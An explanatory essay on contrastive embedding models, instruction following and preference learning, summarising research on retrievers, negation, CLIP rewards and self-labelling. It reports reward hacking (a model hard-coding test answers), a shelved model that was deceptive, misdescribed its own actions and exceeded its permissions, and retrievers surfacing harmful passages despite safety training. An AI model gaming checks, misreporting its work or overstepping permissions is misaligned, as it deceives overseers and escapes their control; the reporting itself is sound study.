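Researchers also call over-optimisation "reward hacking", especially when a model finds a way to earn the reward without doing the task. RLVR avoids the biases of human labelers but not this problem. If a program checks code with three known tests, a model can pass by returning the three expected answers without solving the problem. Shapira and colleagues class such cases as faults in the specification, because a correct checker would have distinguished real solutions from hard-coded answers. A faulty checker may be easier to fix than a bias shared by thousands of human judgements, if someone notices the fault.

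The effects may extend beyond the tasks that the checker covers. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in languages other than English and to answer questions about code, although its fine-tuning data contained very little of either. A tendency to satisfy the checker instead of the user could in principle generalise in the same way.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October, after internal tests of its alignment. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and tended to exceed its permissions. It had also become better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and OpenAI's head of safety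 systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. The company had not yet established the cause. Such models go through several kinds of training, so the reports are not evidence that RLHF in particular was at fault. OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and apply more reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

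## Why an embedding model does not follow instructions

RLHF changes a model's probability distribution over responses, and an embedding model has no such distribution. Given a request such as "Explain why bread dough rises", an embedding model can at most help a search program fetch a stored explanation. Some embedding models accept instructions, and a new family of models uses embeddings to choose what a software agent should do next. Whether these models follow instructions depends on what their training pairs reward and who writes the candidate responses.

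### Ranking texts and writing them

In principle, a program could use an embedding model to answer a request by scoring every possible reply against the request and picking the best. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 tokens. A language model avoids this search by building the reply one token at a time, with 50,000 options at each step. An embedding model doesn't give the next-token probabilities needed for this, because cosine similarity compares two finished texts.

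Even an unlimited search could pick a bad reply. The best contrastive score $s^*(x,y)$ measures how much more often reply $y$ accompanies request $x$ than it would by chance. To get from there to the probability of the reply, a program also needs to know how common the reply is overall, $p(y)$:

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(y)\,e^{s^*(x,y)}$$

A contrastive model does not estimate $p(y)$, the probability of a text $y$. Its training candidates are nearly always real texts, so the loss rarely directly lowers the score of a jumble such as "dough yeast gas rise why bread". The jumble might score higher than a sensible explanation, even though a language model would give it a very low probability.

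Another network can reconstruct a text from its embedding. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained one in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* and recovered 92 per cent of 32-token texts exactly. Given the embedding of a request, such a network reconstructs the request rather than answering it.

Reward models can't write responses either. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) groups them with contrastive models in a class of models that make decisions quickly without generating text.

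### An instruction as part of the text

The text that an embedding model places nearest to a request depends on its training pairs. A model trained to match each sentence with itself, like the simplest version of SimCSE, would probably place "Tell me why dough rises" nearest to "Explain why dough rises". A model trained on questions and answers would place a passage about yeast nearest. Retrieving that passage doesn't show that the model follows instructions, because the same passage would probably also rank first for "Explain why dough rises without mentioning yeast", where the extra words bring the request closer to texts about yeast.

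Embedding models show the same weakness on exam questions that ask which option is *not* true. In *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, Mantha (2026) trained small networks on top of frozen language models to place medical questions near their correct answers. The option with the highest cosine similarity to the question is the model's choice. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would score 25 per cent.

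| Model | Questions with "except", "not" or similar words | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, no contrastive training | 24.2 | 29.8 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Granite-4.2-3B, trained | 35.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 34.9 | 48.7 |

The largest model did best on ordinary questions and worst of the three trained models on negated ones. A baseline that ignored the question and chose the option most often correct in training scored 28 per cent on both kinds, so the negated questions don't seem to have more easily guessed answers. The trained models do use the question, since accuracy fell to chance when Mantha paired questions with the options of other questions.

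*Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tests whether a question can change which aspect of a text an embedding represents. In one example, a bank customer writes that the exchange rates are confusing and asks how the bank sets them. A model should place this message near other confused messages when asked what the customer feels, and near other questions about exchange rates when asked what the customer needs. Embedding models trained without instructions placed texts according to the question in about half of the cases, no better than if they had ignored it.

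The embeddings did contain the relevant information. In a collection of news articles, a simple classifier could identify a story's country from its embedding with 94 to 96 per cent accuracy, even though the articles did not cluster by country. An embedding is a weighted average over a text's tokens. Luo and Chatziafratis point out that nothing in an ordinary embedding model's weights responds to a question, so the model treats the question as more text to represent.

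### Contrastive training with instructions

Developers can include instructions in the training pairs. In *One Embedder, Any Task*, Su, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained InstructOR contrastively on 330 datasets. They put a short instruction before each text, naming the kind of text and the task.

The loss doesn't automatically reward a model for obeying these instructions. With an instruction $q$ added to the text $x$, the best score becomes

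$$s^*(x,q,y)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,q)}{p(y)}+c(x,q)$$

If a text $x$ has the same right partner $y$ under every instruction $q$, then $p(y\mid x,q)$ equals $p(y\mid x)$, and a model can reach the lowest possible loss while ignoring the instruction. Using the instruction can lower the loss only when the right partner depends on it.

FollowIR, a benchmark by Weller, Chang and colleagues (2025), tests whether search models respond to changes in instructions. It uses collections from TREC, a long-running series of search system evaluations, in which human assessors wrote detailed descriptions of what counted as relevant to each query. Weller and colleagues altered these descriptions so that some of the relevant documents no longer qualified, but kept the queries the same. A model that follows the instructions should therefore rank those documents lower.

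Their measure, p-MRR, compares a document's rank under the original instruction, $R_{\text{old}}$, with its rank under the altered one, $R_{\text{new}}$:

$$\text{p-MRR}=\begin{cases}1-R_{\text{old}}/R_{\text{new}} & \text{if the document stays in place or moves down}\\ R_{\text{new}}/R_{\text{old}}-1 & \text{if it moves up}\end{cases}$$

A document that falls from rank 5 to rank 20 scores 0.75, one that stays in place scores 0, and one that rises from 20 to 5 scores −0.75. The benchmark averages these values and multiplies the result by 100. Most of the search models scored close to zero or below. They used the instructions mainly as extra keywords and did poorly with longer instructions. The exceptions were mostly larger models and instruction-tuned language models that had not been trained for search.

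Keyword matching can easily raise the ranking of documents that an instruction excludes. If an altered instruction excludes articles about wind farms, adding "wind farms" to the query moves its embedding closer to those of the excluded articles.

In 2024, Weller, Van Durme and colleagues trained Promptriever to follow instructions by changing the training data. They used questions and passages from MS MARCO to generate nearly 500,000 examples with detailed instructions. The negatives included passages that answered the question but violated the instruction, so the model could no longer lower its loss by matching the subject alone. Promptriever scored 14.3 points higher on p-MRR than a comparable model trained without instructions.

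*ABC* (2025) applies a similar idea to images. It first trains a model contrastively, much as CLIP was trained, then teaches it to combine an image with an instruction. Different instructions refer to different aspects of the same image, so the model cannot find the right match from the image alone.

Recent text models have also become better at responding to instructions. Luo and Chatziafratis score models on the customer messages using a scale where 100 means ignoring the question and 200 means always following it. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, trained with instructions, scored 190. But it scored slightly below zero on a test that gave each pair of sentences its own instruction, where a perfect score is 100. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that training with one instruction for a whole task teaches a model to shift all of that task's embeddings in the same direction. A uniform shift can't be the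 full explanation, because it would leave the distances between the customer messages unchanged and so could not produce a score of 190.

These results weaken the claim that embedding models can't use instructions at all. If a model is trained on suitable pairs, an instruction can control which texts count as close, but someone still has to supply the texts.

### Using a chat model's attention

Some methods use a language model instead of contrastive training to make embeddings respond to instructions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built InBedder, which treats the instruction as a question about the text. They trained a language model to answer such questions briefly and took the embedding from its internal vectors at the point where the answer begins. Two texts then have similar embeddings if they lead to similar answers.

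Luo and Chatziafratis avoided further training altogether. Their method, Attention Relay, gives a chat model the text followed by the question, and records how much attention it pays to each token of the text just before it would start to answer. An embedding model then processes the same text without the question. If $r_i$ is the weight that it normally gives token $i$ and $w_i$ is the chat model's attention to the same part of the text, the new weight is

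$$r_i'=\frac{r_i\,w_i}{\sum_k r_k\,w_k}$$

Suppose a message has five tokens and the embedding model normally weights them equally, at 0.2 each. If the chat model puts 0.6 of its attention on "confusing" and 0.1 on each of the others, "confusing" contributes 60 per cent of the embedding instead of 20.

Relaying the attention of Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, to five embedding models raised their scores on the customer messages from 100 to between 125 and 158. Most of the gain came from which words received more weight, since at most about a third of it remained when Luo and Chatziafratis shuffled the weights within each text.

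The method can bring out only what the embedding model already represents. If an article mentions Kyoto but not Japan, a set of weights can't supply the chat model's knowledge that Kyoto is in Japan. For four of the five embedding models, the improvement in grouping articles by country was two to six times larger when an article named the country or its people than when it did not.

### The Contrastive Language Model

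The best counter-example to the argument so far is the Contrastive Language Model (CLM), which researchers at Stanford and NVIDIA announced in September 2026. It belongs to a group of models that choose among options without generating text. The first to attract wide attention was TypeSafe's Jev, which takes a text and a question and returns numbers, such as a probability for each option (Willison, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, 2026). TypeSafe's founder, Diogo Almeida, who worked on instruction-following at OpenAI, writes in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that Jev "gives up string generation" in exchange for speed.

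CLM does a similar job with embeddings. One part embeds the current state, such as a customer's message or an agent's progress on a task, and another embeds each action the agent could take. CLM then picks the action whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the state's. Each part adds a small network to the same frozen language model, Qwen3-8B, and the developers trained only these two networks, using InfoNCE.

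Park (2026), in *CLM(Contrastive LM)*, a Korean summary of the developers' announcement, sets out three stages of training:

1. About 60 million questions paired with their answers taught the model general matching.
2. About 30 million plausible but wrong answers, written by another language model, served as hard negatives.
3. About a million records of agents at work taught it to match situations with decisions. The developers mixed in earlier question-and-answer data so that the model would keep its general ability.

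The developers tested whether the model could find the right answer among ten wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 52.1 per cent after the first stage to 69.2 per cent after the second, against 9 per cent for guessing. They also tested it on games and on choosing software tools, without training it for those tasks. They report that it performed about as well as Jev overall, with up to nine times less delay, although success rates varied by task. It is faster because the embeddings of the actions are stored, so with four fixed actions, each new decision takes one pass through the language model instead of five. DonanımHaber's *Stanford ve NVIDIA'nın geliştirdiği CLM, yapay zekâyı çok daha hızlı hâle getirebilir* notes that this advantage depends on having many candidates or reusing the same ones.

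*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, 2026) independently tested CLM on descriptions of computer programs. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen malicious program above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5. CLM scored 0.72 when asked directly whether a program was malware. The 13 models in the study, including two ordinary language models, scored between 0.40 and 0.86 on this question, so a weak result here is not specific to contrastive training.

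CLM did much better when the researchers asked it 32 narrower questions, such as whether a program injects code into another, and trained a classifier to combine the answers. It scored 0.976, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.949 on the same questions using its probabilities for "yes" and "no". Contrastive training can therefore make a language model's knowledge more useful for some decisions. Training new networks on CLM's embeddings for this task raised the score to 0.994.

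When a request only requires choosing from a known list, picking the right action is a real but limited way of carrying it out. DonanımHaber gives the example of a bank customer whose card was charged twice for one purchase. The options are a refund, a request for details and no action. Suppose the cosine similarities between these options and the customer's message are 0.52, 0.48 and 0.40, respectively. CLM multiplies the similarities by 100 before turning them into probabilities, so the refund gets about 98 per cent and the request for details about 2 per cent. If the bank had left the refund off the list, the request for details would get more than 99.9 per cent.

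The message and its similarity to that option are the same in both cases. As Park explains, the probabilities only compare the options on the list and don't estimate whether an action will succeed. If the right action isn't on the list, CLM can't propose it. Someone also has to write the apology to the customer.

Embedding each option separately also causes a problem when an option has no meaning without the others. Mantha, whose medical models follow CLM's design, had to remove questions with options such as "all of the above" for this reason. Requests such as "choose the cheaper of the two" could cause the same problem.

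CLM's abilities also do not come entirely from its contrastive training. Luo and Chatziafratis list Qwen3-8B among the instruction-tuned models, separately from its base version, so the frozen network had already learned to respond to requests. Mantha found signs of this inherited ability in the same network. When he added a prompt asking for a one-word answer and compared the resulting vectors without any contrastive training, the comparison identified the right medical option 34.0 per cent of the time.

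### Base models can be prompted into answering

A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions either, but a user can often get an answer from it by changing the prompt. Lee (2026) recalls in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that GPT-3 could translate and answer trivia questions without training for each task, two years before OpenAI turned it into a chatbot. If a prompt contains three questions with good answers and then a fourth question, the most likely continuation is a fourth answer. The base model can produce that answer because, according to Barolo, pretraining maps the statistical distribution of human language, which includes many pages of questions and answers.

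Two papers from 2023 suggested that post-training adds less to a model's ability to follow instructions than many researchers had thought. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses, without RLHF. People judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of comparisons. The team proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which style to use with users.

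In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues introduced URIAL, a method that leaves the model's parameters unchanged and puts a general instruction and as few as three example exchanges before the user's request. They also compared base models with their post-trained versions token by token, and found that both usually favoured the same next token. Most of the differences were stylistic, such as opening phrases and safety disclaimers.

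Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, that prompting with URIAL still did worse than instruction fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a test of conversations, especially with more capable base models. More and better examples narrowed the gap. Luo and Chatziafratis's experiments also show that, by default, a base model doesn't process a text the way a chat model does. The attention of the four base models they tested changed far less with the question than that of chat models. They gave these base models no example exchanges, so better prompting might change the result.

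*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating matching from answering. The researchers fine-tuned base models on good responses without the instructions, and the models still learned to follow instructions. A likely reason is that the base models could already match responses to instructions. They usually gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a good response to a different instruction, and they did so about as often as instruction-tuned models.

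This comparison is close to the task a model learns in contrastive training. A base model can do it well and still continue a request with more requests, so skill at matching is not enough to make a model answer. But the base model also has a distribution over continuations, which a few examples in the prompt can shift towards answers. If a user puts the same examples before a request to an embedding model, it returns one vector for the longer text. Developers usually remove the layer that could have turned its internal vectors into an answer when they build the embedding model.

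## Why closeness in meaning is not preference

An embedding model can't write replies, but it can rank existing ones. Cosine similarity could replace a reward model if the closest reply were always the one people liked best. Rankings by similarity and by preference often agree, because an irrelevant reply is usually also a bad one, but they can also be opposite.

Suppose someone asks on a support forum why their printer stops halfway through a page. "Same problem here" makes up 3 per cent of the replies to such questions and 0.01 per cent of all replies, so it is 300 times more common here than by chance. A correct explanation of the fault makes up 0.2 per cent of the replies to these questions and 0.001 per cent of all replies, a ratio of 200. The best contrastive score is the logarithm of this ratio, up to a constant. Suppose also that nine raters in ten prefer the correct explanation.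 (All these numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Frequency compared with chance | Contrastive score | Raters who prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same problem here" | 300 times | 5.7 | 10% |
| Correct explanation | 200 times | 5.3 | 90% |

With only these two candidates, a perfectly trained contrastive model would give "Same problem here" a probability of 300/500, or 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the raters' choices give the correct explanation a reward 2.2 points higher, since ln 9 ≈ 2.2. More training data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the contrastive model already estimates its ratios exactly.

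A base language model would do no better. "Same problem here" is 15 times as common among the replies as the correct explanation, so the model would write it 15 times as often.

Developers could fix the ranking by pairing each question only with the reply its asker marked as the solution. "Same problem here" would then rarely appear as a positive, and its score would fall. But those marks are people's judgements of the replies, so the preference would come from the choice of data, not from the contrastive loss.

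### Harmful passages in search results

The difference also shows up in real search models. In *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025) built a test, AdvBench-IR, from 520 harmful requests in an existing collection. They had a chat model without strong safeguards write a matching passage for each request, then mixed these passages with text from Wikipedia. Six embedding models searched the combined text. For comparison, the models also searched for answers to harmless questions from two standard datasets.

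The table shows how often a correct passage was among the top five results, in per cent.

| Embedding model | Harmful requests | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 34.4 | 66.5 | 70.0 |
| Contriever | 71.9 | 66.5 | 73.1 |
| Promptriever | 78.1 | 73.9 | 80.2 |
| NV-Embed | 78.5 | 78.8 | 82.3 |
| BGE-en-icl | 78.5 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| LLM2Vec | 81.9 | 75.9 | 81.1 |

The four models built on large language models had the highest scores in every column, so the models that were better at finding harmless passages were generally also better at finding harmful ones. However, DPR and Contriever did equally well on Natural Questions, but Contriever found twice as many of the harmful passages.

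These results are expected from contrastive training, because a passage that fulfills a request is relevant to it and the loss does not penalize harm. Whether a search engine should return the passage depends on who is searching and why. For example, a moderator looking for such passages to delete would want this ranking.

LLM2Vec and Promptriever are built on language models that had already had safety training. BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy found that this training carried over poorly to search. A likely reason is that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, and an embedding model cannot refuse. They caution that embedding models may favour text written by language models, so the rates could differ for harmful pages from the real web.

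### Embedding the likely response

A later method tries to carry the refusals over. In LLM2Vec-Gen, BehnamGhader and colleagues train a model to represent the response that a chat model would give to a text, instead of the text itself. The training works as follows:

1. A chat model writes its own responses to 160,000 questions.
2. An LLM2Vec model built on the same chat model turns each response into an embedding $e$.
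3. A program adds ten special tokens to the end of each question and runs the chat model on the result. Small added networks turn the internal vectors at those ten positions into a single embedding $\hat e$.
4. Training adjusts the special tokens and the small networks, and leaves the chat model's own parameters unchanged.

The loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2-\sum_j\log P(r_j\mid p,r_{<j})$$

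The first part brings the question's embedding close to that of the response. In the second, $r_j$ is the $j$th token of the response and $p$ is a set of vectors computed from the special tokens. This part trains those vectors to hold enough information for the chat model to reconstruct its response. After training, the model needs only one pass over a question, without writing a response. If the chat model would refuse a request, the request's embedding should end up near that of a refusal and further from that of the requested passage.

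BehnamGhader and colleagues tested this on AdvBench-IR with a collection of 1,796 passages. The table shows how often the harmful passage was among the top five results, so lower is better. It also gives scores on BRIGHT, a set of searches that require reasoning, where higher is better.

| Chat model | Harmful passages, LLM2Vec | Harmful passages, LLM2Vec-Gen | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec | BRIGHT, LLM2Vec-Gen |
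|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31.5 | 25.2 | 10.8 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7 | 36.2 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.8 | 42.5 | 15.7 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 45.0 | 14.9 | 20.2 |

The largest relative reduction in harmful results was 22.6 per cent, for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The method made every model safer and better at search on BRIGHT, so the safety gain didn't come from weakening search. But the largest model still found the harmful passage for 45 per cent of requests, more than the smallest model did without the method.

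Refusals usually name what they refuse, which may explain why the reduction was not greater. Refusals to 100 different requests had an average cosine similarity of 0.38 to one another, compared with 0.52 for the requests themselves, so the refusals were not all the same generic message. This helps a search system tell the requests apart, but a refusal that mentions a topic may still be fairly close to passages about it.

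The safety gain depends on which chat model writes the training responses. The 4-billion-parameter version generally retrieved more harmful passages than the ordinary LLM2Vec models when it was trained on responses from the smallest chat model. Refusals come from the chat model's post-training, and the contrastively trained teacher only provides a way to represent them.

### Statements and their negations

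People's preferences can depend on a single word. "You can take these two medicines together" and "You can't take these two medicines together" cover the same subject in almost the same words, but at most one of them is good advice.

Many embedding models place such sentences very close together. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) gives an example with three sentences. Human raters scored the first two as near-paraphrases, with a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, and the third negates the first. The embedding model gte-base-en-v1.5 gave the paraphrases a cosine similarity of 0.82, but gave the first sentence and its negation 0.94. Most of the general-purpose embedding models in the comparison made the same mistake.

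This matters when developers use embeddings to grade answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) compared several sentences with a reference answer. A language model's conclusion was the closest, but the negation of the reference answer came second. A grader that relied on this similarity could give a high mark to an answer that means the opposite of the correct one.

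The cause is not always that the model has failed to notice the negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined models that, like CLIP, embed images and texts in one space. For an object X, it measured how much the word "not" moves the text's embedding $g$:

$$\Delta_X=g(\text{not X})-g(\text{X})$$

This shift was about 31 per cent as long as the embedding itself and pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 between the shifts. The word therefore moves the embedding in the right direction, since ranking images by this direction alone put an image without the object above one with it about 70 per cent of the time.

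However, the effect on the final score is small. If $s$ is an image's embedding, then, leaving aside the scaling of vectors to length one,

$$s\cdot g(\text{not X})=s\cdot g(\text{X})+s\cdot\Delta_X$$

Along the direction of the shift, images with the object averaged −0.017 and images without it averaged +0.008. Suppose that a photograph of a dog scores 0.30 for "a dog" and a photograph of an empty garden scores 0.20. Adding the corresponding average to each score gives 0.283 and 0.208, so the photograph of the dog still scores higher for "not a dog". *Similarity Is Not Logic* therefore attributes the failure to the interface, meaning how the model's scores are read, rather than to what the embeddings represent.

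Contrastive training can also reduce the problem. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) further trains text embedding models on contrastive examples of negation and hedging generated by a large language model. It reports that the variety of these examples matters more than their number. This fits the SimCSE result that contradictions worked well as hard negatives.

Separating a statement from its negation in an embedding space doesn't show which of the two is better. "You can take these together" is the right answer for one pair of medicines and a dangerous answer for another. Even when one of the two statements is always better, the distance between them doesn't show which one.

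### Similarity as a reward

Reinforcement learning is a harder test of similarity scores, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly. Several teams have used CLIP-type models in place of a reward model, mostly to train simulated robots and game characters.

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) described each task in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". After each movement, the reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of that sentence and an image of the simulated robot. Nobody wrote a reward function for the task or compared the robot's attempts during training.

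The robot succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight tasks: standing up, kneeling, raising its arms, sitting in the lotus position and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of attempts, and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. Its round feet may have prevented the last. Rocamonde and colleagues think the other two failures happened because CLIP couldn't tell those poses well enough from ordinary standing, which they closely resemble.

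To measure these success rates, one of the researchers watched 100 attempts at each task by the version of the robot with the highest CLIP reward, and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Rocamonde and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure might be biased.

The reward also depended heavily on the image. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the robot succeeded at kneeling 36 per cent of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91 per cent, and a better camera position raised it to 100. The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. The robot knelt every time when trained with the largest of four models but never with the other three, even though the smaller models' rewards agreed better with human labels as the models grew.

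Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to remove irrelevant information from the reward. They added a baseline description, "a humanoid robot", and drew a line $L$ through its embedding and that of the task description. If $s$ is the image's embedding and $g$ is the task's, both with length one, the adjusted reward is

$$R_\alpha(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\lVert\alpha\,\text{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)s-g\big\rVert^2$$

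where $\text{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line nearest to $s$. At $\alpha=0$, this equals $s\cdot g$, the ordinary cosine similarity. At $\alpha=1$, only the image's position along the line counts, so the background and the robot's appearance have less influence. Intermediate values mostly agreed best with human labels of which poses were correct. The improvement was greater for smaller models.

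These experiments show that similarity can work as a reward when a person can describe the desired result and a successful result looks like the description. The person states the preference in a sentence, and CLIP measures how well the image matches it. The reward therefore doesn't reflect any preference the sentence leaves out. For example, "a humanoid robot kneeling" doesn't specify whether the robot should lower itself gently or drop to its knees. Rocamonde and colleagues expect such gaps to become more common as tasks become more complex, and recommend independent monitoring of systems trained this way.

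For language models, it is harder to find a description that good replies resemble. If a developer rewarded replies for their similarity to "a helpful and honest answer", a reply that merely promised to be helpful and honest might score higher than a correct explanation of a printer fault, because the explanation is about printers. A policy trained on this reward could learn to make such promises, much as policies exploit the mistakes of an ordinary reward model. Comparing each reply with a good reference answer would work better, but someone would have to supply the reference, and the embedding model would have to distinguish that answer from its negation.

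Later work has extended the method to more tasks, but it still needs a stated goal. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) trained a single agent to pursue thousands of language goals, using CLIP without fine-tuning and no true rewards during training. Other systems first fine-tuned CLIP on Minecraft videos, and one of them added a reward for completing the task when one was available. *FuRL* (2024) treats the rewards from these models as "fuzzy" and tries to work around their weaknesses.

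### Human-like similarity and human values

Similarity can still make preferences easier to learn. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, by Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, provides the best evidence for this. They collected human ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. A learning program repeatedly chose among some of these actions and received a reward close to the human rating of its choice. The aim was to learn people's values while choosing as few bad actions as possible.

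The program's representations came from an existing language or embedding model and stayed fixed. Only the link between these representations and the ratings changed. To predict the ratings of new actions, a program of this kind can use

$$\hat y=K_*^\top K^{-1}y$$

where $y$ contains the ratings received so far, $K$ contains the similarities among the rated actions, and $K_*$ contains their similarities to the new ones.

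Suppose people have rated two actions −2 and −1, on a scale where 0 is neutral. The two actions have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.6 to a third action that is also harmful. The formula predicts −1.2 for the third action, so the program can avoid it without trying it first. If the program's representations gave each of the two actions a similarity of only 0.2 to the third, the prediction would be −0.4. Representations that group actions as people do therefore reduce harmful mistakes.

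But the formula multiplies the similarities by the ratings. If a second person rated every action the opposite way, the first two ratings would be +2 and +1, and the prediction for the third action would be +1.2. The similarities would be the same for both people. They determine how far each rating spreads to other actions, and the ratings determine whether the program should seek or avoid those actions.

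Wynn and colleagues call representational alignment helpful "although not sufficient" for learning values. In their simulations, programs with poorly aligned representations did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity between actions. In a control experiment, the reward was the number of characters in each description. Human-like similarities were not the best choice for that task, so their benefit is specific to learning human values.

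The benefit also varied among the study's ten kinds of rating, which included honesty and fairness. Closer agreement with human similarity judgments did not significantly improve the programs' predictions of how difficult new actions were. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual. The raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the results don't show whether one set of similarities would suit people from different cultures equally well.

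Researchers can also train models directly on human similarity judgements. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw three pictures at a time, from a set of 1,854 objects, and picked the odd one out. The experimenters then adjusted a vision network's embeddings to predict these choices. If $v_i$, $v_j$ and $v_k$ are the adjusted embeddings of the three objects, the probability that people treat $i$ and $j$ as the matching pair is

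$$P(i,j)=\frac{e^{v_i\cdot v_j}}{e^{v_i\cdot v_j}+e^{v_i\cdot v_k}+e^{v_j\cdot v_k}}$$

If the dot product is 2 for a hammer and a spanner, and 0.5 for either tool and a kitten, the model gives a probability of 0.69 that people pick the kitten as the odd one out. The adjusted embeddings, trained with a further contrastive loss to preserve the network's original local structure, agreed better with human perception and improved results on other vision tasks.

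This training uses human choices and a loss much like that of a reward model, but it doesn't teach the network what people prefer, because they were asked to pick the odd one out. Someone who picks the kitten may like it more or less than the tools. In RLHF, people are asked which response they prefer.

Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour, and Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that they aren't necessary for it either. Closer agreement with human representations also doesn't always make learning easier. In one experiment they review, models with very high or very low agreement learned new tasks from fewer examples than models with a medium level of agreement.

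### Preferences without human labels

If similarity doesn't supply preferences, it may seem that people have to label examples for every new task. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) challenges that view. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), fine-tunes a pretrained language model on labels that the model generates itself. The examples might be pairs of replies, with a label for whether the first reply is better. The version for large datasets works as follows:

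1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. A program finds labels that contradict each other and corrects them. For instance, reply A can't be better than reply B if B is also better than A.
3. The program divides the examples into several groups, keeping those that could contradict each other together. For each group, it trains the model on all the other groups and uses the result to relabel the examples that were left out.
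4. It corrects any new contradictions, combines the groups and trains the model on the updated labels. Then it repeats the process from the third step.

Relabelling makes the labels more predictable from one another, because labels that don't fit the pattern of the rest are more likely to change than those that do.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), ICM and several related methods have matched supervised fine-tuning on correct labels while using only unlabelled questions and a pretrained model that had not been fine-tuned for the task. These results count against the claim that human labels are always necessary.

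The same paper explains why this can work. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of the model's behaviours. For a set of labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$ on examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, this can be written in logarithmic form as

$$C=\log P(y_1,\dots,y_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

where $P$ comes from the pretrained model. The negative of $C$ is the length of the shortest description of the labels under that model. If one set of labels has a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000, their description lengths are 4.6 and 9.2, and the method favours the first set. Choosing the shorter description guards against labels that fit no general rule. The pretrained model is a good basis for this measure because it has learned from the largest available sample of text.

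Making the labels coherent is unsupervised, but *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* calls the whole procedure, including pretraining, semi-supervised. People wrote most of the pretraining text, which includes reviews, complaints, corrections and arguments about what makes an answer good. A model trained to predict this text has to learn a great deal about people's preferences.

Coherence alone could not establish which replies are better. Suppose ICM has found a coherent set of labels for which replies are better, and someone reverses every label. A model trained on the reversed labels of some groups would predict the reversed labels of the others about as well as before, and the reversed set would also contain no contradictions. The pretrained model favours the original labels because it has learned from human text how people use the word "better".

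This also limits which preferences such a method can find. A pretrained model may have learned that most people prefer a correct explanation to "Same problem here", but it can't learn that a particular company wants every support reply to end with a case number unless someone provides that information. When people disagree about which reply is better, a coherent set of labels can favor one side, but its coherence doesn't show that the developer or the users wanted that side.

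## The loss function that preference training shares with contrastive learning

A model trained with a contrastive loss can learn what people prefer if the data is suitable, even though cosine similarity doesn't measure preference. The loss that trains a reward model is InfoNCE with a single negative, and DPO applies the same loss directly to a language model. Because preference training and contrastive pretraining share this type of loss, the reasons contrastive pretraining doesn't produce preference alignment are which texts form the pairs and what the score controls.

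### InfoNCE with one negative

Suppose that a contrastive model has to pick the true partner $y_+$ of a text $x$ from only two candidates, and call the other candidate $y_-$. If $s$ is the score, which in an embedding model is the cosine divided by the temperature, the InfoNCE loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(x,y_+)}}{e^{s(x,y_+)}+e^{s(x,y_-)}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x,y_+)-s(x,y_-))}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y_+)-s(x,y_-)\big)$$

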